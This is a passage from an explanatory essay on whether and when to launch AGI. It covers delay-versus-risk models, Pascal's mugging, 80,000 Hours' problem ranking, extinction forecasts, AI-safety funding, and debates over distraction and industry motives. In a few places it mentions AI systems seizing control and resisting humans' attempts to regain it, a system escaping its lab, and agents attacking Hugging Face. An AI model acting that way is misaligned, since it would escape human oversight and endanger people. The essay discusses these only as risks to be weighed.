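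But Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would waste only a tiny part of what they offer, while extinction would waste all of it. If people could use the stars for a billion years, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point would justify a delay of 1% of that time, or ten million years. In the formula for delay, B + L becomes so large that almost any reduction in the risk justifies waiting a year.

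Even on this view, people should not wait forever, because something else might destroy them in the meantime. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs the danger of AGI against this background danger. In such a model, people should keep waiting if another year of safety work improves their chance of surviving AGI by more than the chance that something else destroys them that year. If nuclear war, engineered diseases and other threats together carried a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction, a year's delay would have to reduce the risk from AGI by about 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could turn out to be a rational gamble for humanity.

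### How much more wealth is worth

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Jones asks how much risk people should accept for faster growth. He finds that the answer depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more. For example, a second coat is less useful than the first, and a tenth is hardly useful at all. The figures here come from his 2023 working paper.

He measures this with a number, γ. The value of a year of life to someone with consumption c is:

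u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

Death has a value of zero, and the constant ū makes being alive better than that. Jones chooses ū to match evidence that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, six times what an average person consumes in a year. If γ is 2 and today's consumption is set to 1, the formula becomes 7 − 1/c. A year of life is then worth 6 today, 6.5 to someone twice as rich and 6.9 to someone ten times as rich, and its value never reaches 7 however rich people become.

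The table shows the largest one-off risk of extinction that Jones's model would accept, compared with never using the AI.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and lifespan doubled to 200 years | Infinite wealth at once, same lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just over 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

When γ is 2, infinite wealth raises the value of a year of life only from 6 to 7. This would justify a risk of one in seven if people would otherwise stay as rich as they are now. Because incomes would grow by 2% a year anyway, the acceptable risk is only half that.

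Longer lives make so much difference because, in the model, a second century of life is worth as much as the first. By Jones's formula, doubling lifespans would justify a risk of about 26% when γ is 2, even if growth did not change. The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends much more on medical advances than on economic growth.

Jones also tried a simpler model in which running the AI brings 10% growth and a fixed risk of extinction each year. Extinction would destroy something worth six times consumption, so a 2% risk means an expected yearly loss of 12% of consumption. That is more than the 10% gain, so people should not start. If the risk is 1%, the expected loss is only 6%. They should then run the AI for 40 years if γ is 1, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times as rich, but for only four and a half years if γ is 2. Jones chose the 1% and 2% figures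 for illustration, and nobody can measure the real risk precisely enough to choose between them.

Placing more weight on the future can either lower or raise the acceptable risk in this model. When γ is 2 and AI brings infinite wealth without lengthening lives, the extra weight lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also doubles lifespans, the extra weight raises it from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too. This assumes that people would never find another way to live longer. If they could do so a century later without the gamble, AI would only bring longer lives a century sooner.

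Jones's comparison leaves out the option of waiting until the risk is lower, which he acknowledges may be best. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, extended the model to include pauses. In August 2025 he reported an error in his code. In the corrected version, some pause was best in some cases.

### A launch date for people now alive

Bostrom's 2003 paper already noted that someone who cares only about existing people has to balance the danger of extinction against the danger of dying of old age first. His 2026 paper tries to calculate the best balance. It assumes that people die at a constant rate m₀ before AGI and at a much lower rate m₁ after a successful launch, while safety work reduces the risk at a steady rate r. Life expectancy is then highest if people launch AGI once the risk has fallen to:

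(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

The next table shows some of the optimal waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The yearly fall is a share of the remaining risk, so a 10% fall takes a 20% risk down to 18%.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk now: 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
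| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

A short wait can be best whether safety improves very slowly or very quickly. If it improves very slowly, people gain little by waiting, and if it improves very quickly, they soon have most of the safety they can get.

However, the model greatly exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay. Bostrom represents a remaining lifespan of 40 years as a 1-in-40 chance of dying every year, so 200 million of today's eight billion people would die in the first year. The real number is about 62 million, because most people now alive will die decades from now. For a delay of a few years, today's death rate is the better guide. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch with Bostrom's figures is after eight months, when the risk reaches about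 19%. With today's death rate, his formula gives a wait of 11 years, until the risk reaches about 6%, or slightly less time if ageing is included.

Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on his exact numbers and tests other assumptions. If people value each year 3% less than the one before, waiting becomes more attractive in many cases, because the extra centuries of life AGI might bring count for less. If life after AGI would be much better than life today, waiting becomes less attractive again.

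### Tiny chances of enormous stakes

If 10²³ future people can outweigh ten million years of delay, they might outweigh almost anything. In the problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands your wallet and says that he will otherwise use magic to kill 10²⁰ people. If you give his story one chance in 10¹⁸ of being true, the expected loss from refusing is 100 lives, so it seems you should hand over the wallet.

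Some of Bostrom's claims seem open to the same objection. Häggström quotes a 2013 paper in which Bostrom says that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth more than a hundred million lives. Häggström is himself very worried about AI, but he wrote in 2016 that the thought of politicians taking this literally made him "extremely uneasy". In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley object that a prominent argument based on the interests of future generations would require reducing the risk even if people alive today had to make extreme sacrifices. They conclude that democratic governments cannot base their policy on this argument.

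The best reply is that the case for precautions does not depend on tiny probabilities or on counting future generations. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies the same kind of analysis to AI. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per head. In most of his scenarios, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk from AI is worthwhile, even if future generations are given no weight.

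Jones compares this with Covid-19, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP to counter a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. The comparison is only partly convincing, because doctors could count Covid deaths and had some idea of what would prevent them. Spending on AI safety is worthwhile only if it makes AI safer.

This reply works less well for one person deciding whether to devote a career to the problem. A career with a one-in-a-billion chance of saving eight billion people would save eight lives on average, which is a good reason to choose it if the estimate is right. But nobody can tell a one-in-a-billion chance from one in a trillion, and at one in a trillion the same career would save less than a hundredth of a life on average.

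Someone could also use a tiny probability to argue for haste, by claiming that AGI has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction from some other cause and that people must therefore build it immediately. Anyone who rejects that argument because the number is a guess should be equally suspicious of guesses that favour caution.

### Whether future people count equally

Some people reject the astronomical numbers for moral reasons. Thorstad mentions philosophers who think creating happy people does not make the world better, and others who worry that our descendants might suffer. On the first view, extinction is terrible for the people it kills but does not harm those who are never born.

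Giving no weight to future people greatly reduces L, but it still leaves eight billion lives. The example of the 62 million yearly deaths counted only those lives, and a year's delay was still justified if it reduced the risk by at least 0.8 percentage points. Someone who holds this view can therefore still favour waiting, though they need better evidence that it would help.

One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that if earlier generations had reasoned as Bostrom does, they would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Another replied that most people care much more about their living relatives than about distant descendants. Both may be right, since what most people care about is not always a good guide to what they should do. Bostrom answered that he does not endorse counting only existing people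 as a complete ethics, but that it may be one part of a more plausible view.

Counting future people for less is a compromise, but it makes little difference unless people also limit how much very large numbers can affect their decisions. Even if each future person counted for only a millionth as much as someone alive now, 10²³ of them would still outweigh the eight billion people alive today.

### People who would die waiting

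A one-year delay could lead to millions of deaths that AGI would have prevented, mostly among people who are old or ill. Bostrom argues that these people, along with the poor, should generally want AGI sooner, because they have less to lose and may not be alive to benefit later. If society gives extra weight to those who are worst off, as many people think it should, the best date for launching AGI is earlier.

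The formula for delay already includes these deaths, so they are not a separate reason to hurry, but they do raise a question of fairness. A 90-year-old might reasonably accept a large risk for a chance of renewed youth, but an AGI that went wrong would also kill children who could otherwise have expected to live 70 more years.

Häggström thinks nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the people it would affect. He does not demand that everyone on Earth agree, since that would amount to a ban. He criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. Bostrom's analysis could still help people decide how to vote. A majority might choose to go ahead, but their consent would address the complaint that a few company leaders are risking everyone else's lives.

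Medical progress without AGI would reduce the conflict between the old and the young. Bostrom imagines that doctors become confident that they can cut age-related decline by 90% within five years. It might then make sense to wait 50 years for safer AGI, because most people now alive could expect to live to see it. Narrow AI that helps to find treatments might therefore save lives and also reduce what people lose by waiting for safer AGI.

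### Whether a pause would make AGI safer

All these calculations assume that safety improves while people wait. If Δp is zero, delay only means that more people die waiting, and if a pause makes AGI more dangerous, it also raises the risk of deaths from AGI itself. Bostrom lists several ways this could happen. Work might move to less careful countries or into secret military projects. Computers might keep improving during the pause, making progress more sudden once the pause ended. A temporary ban might also become permanent, and the benefits of AGI would then be lost.

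The danger of a pause depends partly on who pauses. A company that is ahead of its rivals can use its lead to work on safety without new laws, and its pause ends when the others catch up. But Bostrom thinks today's leads last a few months at most, and OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were shorter than that. An international ban could last much longer, but it would need strict enforcement, and he worries that this enforcement power could lead towards worldwide tyranny.

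He thinks people will learn most about safety once they have an AGI to study, so he suggests moving quickly until they can build one and then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) reaches a different conclusion with a model of rapid AI progress. A month's pause at the start of its main scenario would raise a 50% chance of survival to about 56%. Later pauses help less, and pauses that begin after about 16 months do more harm than good, because by then the existing system is dangerous and a pause can prevent little further danger from new ones.

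In the model, developers also gain more from an early pause if they move computers from ordinary research to safety research. They then learn about twice as fast, which roughly doubles the value of the pause's first month.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* accepts that a later pause could be worth more if stronger systems made safety research much more productive, as Bostrom expects. His advice also depends on keeping a finished AGI secure while people study it. If the AGI were likely to escape, or if thieves could copy it, it would be better to pause before building it.

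## Why AGI is ranked above other global problems

Malaria kills hundreds of thousands of people a year, and a nuclear war could kill billions. People who rank AGI above such problems usually claim both that it differs from them in kind and that an extra person or dollar would do more good on AGI than elsewhere. These claims are separate, because a problem could be unlike any other even if nobody could do much about it.

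### What sets AGI apart

In *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, 80,000 Hours argues that AGI could affect nearly every other problem because an intelligent machine could learn any task, including invention. It could, for instance, produce cheap clean energy or meat without animals. An axe makes people better at cutting, and the printing press and the computer sped up invention, but people still had to do the inventing.

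This gives people a reason to think about AGI whatever they care about most. Someone who wants to end factory farming, for example, should ask whether AGI would bring cheap substitutes for meat or more efficient factory farms. This doesn't mean everyone should work on AGI instead, because even if AGI makes malaria easy to cure in 2040, children in malarial areas need bed nets now.

AGI could also take control from humans and resist their attempts to regain it. The survivors of a nuclear war that killed 99% of people could try to rebuild without that kind of opposition. Few other hazards could leave people alive but permanently disempowered, though an unending worldwide dictatorship would come close.

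Finally, AGI may arrive soon. 80,000 Hours reports that the median forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site, has dropped from 50 years away to five since 2020. This matters because people need safeguards in place before the danger arrives. Nuclear war could also start at any time, and an engineered pandemic may be close too, so AGI is unusual for combining all these features rather than for its timing alone.

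### Scale, neglect and tractability

To decide which problems to recommend, 80,000 Hours asks how large each one is, how few resources it gets, and how much progress extra work would bring. *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, an older account of the method, measures progress by the share of a problem that people would solve if they doubled the resources. That share might be 10% or more for an easy problem and 1% for a hard one. The good done by an extra dollar is then roughly proportional to:

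S × T / R

S is the good that would come from solving the whole problem, T is the share of the problem that doubling annual spending would solve, and R is what people already spend on it each year.

80,000 Hours estimates, very roughly, that governments and donors spend $100 billion a year on climate change, $10 billion on catastrophic pandemics and $1 billion on keeping AI aligned and under control. If climate change and AI were equally large problems and equally easy to make progress on, an extra dollar spent on AI would do 100 times as much good as one spent on climate change. If progress on AI were ten times harder, an extra dollar there would still do ten times as much good.

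The formula assumes that each doubling of spending solves the same share of the problem, so going from $1 million to $2 million achieves as much as going from $1 billion to $2 billion. That is plausible for vaccination, where health workers can reach the easiest places first. It is less plausible for a young science, where early money may fund ideas that fail, or for any project where half a solution is worthless, such as a bridge. In those cases, a small budget is poor evidence that the next dollar will achieve much.

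It is harder to rank AGI above global health than above climate change, because some global health charities have measured their results. 80,000 Hours cites charities that can save a child's life for about $3,000, so $1 billion would save some 330,000 lives. If each percentage point of extinction risk counts as 80 million lives, $1 billion spent on AI safety would have to cut the risk by only about 0.004 percentage points to do as well. The money could plausibly achieve this, but the result would be harder to check than that of a malaria charity, which can count the nets it distributes. Nobody could detect such a small change in extinction risk, or rule out that the money had made things worse.

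### The ranking and its assumptions

80,000 Hours has ranked AI first since 2016. For years its profile of the problem was mainly about machines with goals that conflict with ours, but *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) announced that 80,000 Hours would cover other dangers from AI more fully. The organization now ranks three problems at the top and considers them nearly tied: losing control of advanced AI, people using AI to concentrate power, and engineered pandemics. Factory farming, global health and climate change rank lower.

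80,000 Hours ranks AI only slightly above pandemics, which is weak support for calling AI a "uniquely" important problem. It thinks pandemics are unusually tractable because governments could look for new germs in sewage, stockpile better masks and install ultraviolet lights that sterilise the air in buildings. It finds progress on AI risk much harder to measure. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, its current profile of the danger from misaligned machines, adds that most respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey thought alignment was harder than other problems in AI. The profile calls the argument for extreme risk strong but not decisive. 80,000 Hours puts AI first mainly because it thinks AI is the most likely cause of an existential catastrophe.

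The order also depends on values and forecasts. 80,000 Hours says that factory farming and global health would move up its ranking if it gave up its views about AGI, existential risk and future generations, and its willingness to back uncertain projects. If it also gave no weight to animals, global health might come first. If it ignored both animals and future generations but still expected AGI to transform the world by 2030, AI and pandemics would plausibly stay on top. Readers can therefore accept the ranking without caring about people in the distant future, as long as they believe AGI could come soon.

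80,000 Hours used to publish numerical scores for global problems. It dropped them because they suggested more precision than it had, according to a reply in the online discussion *Should 80,000 Hours be more transparent about how they rank*. It also says its current ranking is almost certainly wrong in some ways. Since April 2025 it has concentrated on AGI and stopped investigating problems unrelated to AI. This weakens the ranking, because it compares up-to-date views on AI with views on malaria or factory farming that rest mostly on older research.

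### The hazards in numbers

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimated the chance that various hazards would cause an existential catastrophe within 100 years. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people, some superforecasters and others experts on particular hazards, made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. In the tournament, extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people were left. The table gives Ord's figures and each group's median forecast of extinction by 2100.

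| Hazard | Ord | Tournament: experts | Tournament: superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| Climate change | 0.1% | – | – |

Ord's estimate for AI is 26 times the superforecasters', partly because he includes catastrophes that people would survive. Yet AI ranks first in every column. The superforecasters thought AI was very unlikely to wipe out humanity, but still about five times more likely to do so than nuclear war. Someone can therefore share their optimism and still agree that AI is the most likely of these hazards to cause human extinction.

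For smaller disasters, the superforecasters ranked nuclear war above AI. They gave nuclear war a 4% chance of killing at least a tenth of the world's people within a five-year period before 2100, and AI about 2%. The experts still put AI first, at 12% against 8% for nuclear war. If extinction is not much worse than losing a tenth of humanity, the superforecasters' figures support working on nuclear weapons more than working on AI.

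Climate change ranks low because even its worst likely effects would leave most of the Earth habitable. 80,000 Hours considers a pessimistic forecast in which warming cuts the world's income by 30%. If economies otherwise grew by 2.5% a year for 75 years, people would be about 4.2 times as rich as today instead of six times. This is a good reason not to expect civilisation to collapse, but average income could rise that much even if there were famines in the poorest countries.

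All these estimates are now old. The tournament took place before ChatGPT came out, and its superforecasters soon proved too cautious about at least one trend. Their median forecast for the most expensive AI training run by 2024 was $35 million, but GPT-4, released in March 2023, reportedly cost $63 million to train. Still, their doubts about extinction were not mainly about timing, since their median forecast rose only to 1% when the organisers asked them to suppose that AGI would exist by 2070.

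Later figures are harder to compare because different groups of forecasters answered different questions. 80,000 Hours cites Metaculus forecasts, gathered over five years, of the chance that each hazard will cut the world's population by a tenth by 2100. The forecasts are about 14% for pandemics, 11% for nuclear war and 2% for climate change. The 10% median in AI Impacts' newest survey is for extinction or permanent disempowerment, a much worse outcome, which suggests that AI still stands out.

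### Whether AGI is still neglected

In 2015 Andrew Ng, a leading AI researcher, compared worrying about an AI takeover to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence Statement on AI Risk. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, which put AI in the same class as those dangers but not above them. Hundreds of scientists and public figures signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

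AI company employees went further in July 2026 with a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. They were not yet asking for the tools to be used. They also warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control it, according to 6abc's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. The signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026).

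The subject is no longer obscure, and the warnings have continued. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, Meta's head of AI, Alexandr Wang, wrote in November that superintelligence was arriving and that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI.

For this ranking, how neglected a problem is depends on how much work people do on it. 80,000 Hours counted about 300 people working on catastrophic risks from AI in 2022. An outside count found 1,100 in 2025, and 80,000 Hours thinks the true figure is now a few thousand. The Nature Conservancy, a single conservation charity, employs about as many people.

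Funding has grown faster. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide to the main donors, reports that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave $409 million to AI safety in 2025 and plans to spend $1 billion on catastrophic risks in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation gave nothing in 2025 and is expected to give $250 million in 2026. The listed donors' giving totals about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. These totals count some money twice and exclude companies' and governments' own safety spending.

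If spending has tripled in a year, the formula implies that an extra dollar now does a third as much good, unless the danger has grown or become easier to reduce. That would weaken the case for prioritizing AI. 80,000 Hours accepts the principle, saying it would have to move its top problems down the list if working on them were common sense. Still, $1.85 billion is less than 2% of its figure for climate change, and far less than the hundreds of billions that companies invest in making AI more powerful.

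Public concern has also brought in few new donors. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* noted that, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big funders had long been in the field. 80,000 Hours thinks that only tens of people work directly on preventing the use of AI to concentrate power, so that problem is much more neglected than alignment.

### AI as an ordinary technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI is not different in kind from technologies like electricity and the internet, which changed daily life enormously but took decades to do so. A new AI method has to become a useful product, and then organisations have to change how they work to benefit from it. When factory owners first bought electric motors, many put one where the steam engine had been and gained little. The large gains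 came decades later, after they redesigned the whole factory around electricity.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly for similar reasons, especially where mistakes are dangerous. A hospital, for example, cannot hand over its patients to a program as soon as it passes a medical exam. They expect more and more human work to consist of directing and checking AI, and they think that audits, monitoring and limits on access can keep people in control even if alignment is imperfect. If they are right, AI might still deserve as much attention as climate change, but there would be much less reason to put it first because there would be much more time to correct mistakes.

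Some evidence supports their view. In the autumn of 2025, the best AI agent could fully complete only 2.5% of a set of real freelance projects, such as architecture and video editing, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. Models have improved a great deal since, so the figure mainly shows how much better AI was at exams than at practical work at the time. 80,000 Hours also admits that mainstream economic forecasts and financial markets still imply ordinary growth.

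However, it argues that AI is unlikely to remain a tool. In chess and in some tests of medical diagnosis, AI alone has outperformed AI paired with a person. Where that happens, a company has a reason to remove the person, even if Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer that it didn't.

A more serious problem for their view is that some dangers do not depend on AI spreading through the economy. An AI company can use a new model in its own research within hours, without retraining hospital staff or persuading a regulator. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in testing and had no customers. Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that AGI would transform most jobs within a year or two, but it offers little protection against a system that escapes from its developer's laboratory.

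### Distraction from present harms

Other critics object less to the forecast than to its effect on public debate. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct their complaint as an argument. Talk of extinction is supposed to have four effects:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for regulating themselves.
- It lets companies turn public discussion towards future risks.
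- It leads politicians to concentrate on future AI when they propose laws.

The critics say these effects together draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and loss of privacy.

Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023, but Swoboda and colleagues see no sign that talk of extinction caused this. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, and it could also account for the rise in worry. More investment might also pay for work on present harms. Executives are prominent in the debate, but people from universities, politics and civil society also signed the 2023 statement.

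Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the charge in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States, some participants saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic danger, while others saw different headlines or none. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern. This is good evidence against the idea that the public has a fixed amount of worry to share out, but weaker evidence about how legislators divide their limited time or donors their limited money.

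Individuals and organizations do face a trade-off. A graduate who takes 80,000 Hours' advice and works on AI cannot spend the same years fighting malaria, and 80,000 Hours itself gave up other research to concentrate on AGI. But choosing one problem over another is a mistake only if the other was more important, so a critic of these choices has to dispute the ranking. Some work also serves both causes. For example, an outside inspector with access to a company's models can test them for both racial bias and dangerous abilities.

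### Whose interests the warnings serve

Timnit Gebru, a prominent critic of the focus on extinction, sees it as a diversion by people who have also invested heavily in AI companies. Talk of extinction might benefit a company by making its product sound powerful, and so worth buying, or by helping its leaders gain a role in writing the rules.

The July letter gives this suspicion some support. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The blogger thezvi notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it as companies, so it was not simply a protest by staff against their employers. Asking for international action also puts little burden on a company until a government agrees to act.

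The same policy can serve both safety and profit, which makes a company's motives hard to judge. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, reports that Anthropic did not sign a statement supporting open models, though other companies did. Anthropic instead called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", in which a rival trains its model on a better model's answers. Such a crackdown might keep dangerous abilities away from hostile governments, but would also protect Anthropic's sales.

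Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, does not object to Wang's claim about the danger, but he complains that Wang offers no remedy. In the November warning, Wang did not say that Meta would slow down or that the government should make it do so. Fithian wants companies to stop training new frontier models immediately, and he thinks the public debate should stop following the industry's lead.

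Self-interest is a reason to trust the companies less, but it does not show that their claims are false. Turing and Good described the danger before an AI industry existed to profit from it, and Hinton left Google so he could speak freely. Even a reader who ignores every statement by a company employee still has to answer the arguments. Actions against a company's own interests, such as the pauses of 2026, are also better evidence of sincerity than letters.

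The warnings also carry a commercial risk. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules were in place. After Wang's post, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a similar ban and asked how many more of the companies' engineers and scientists would have to warn Congress before it acted.
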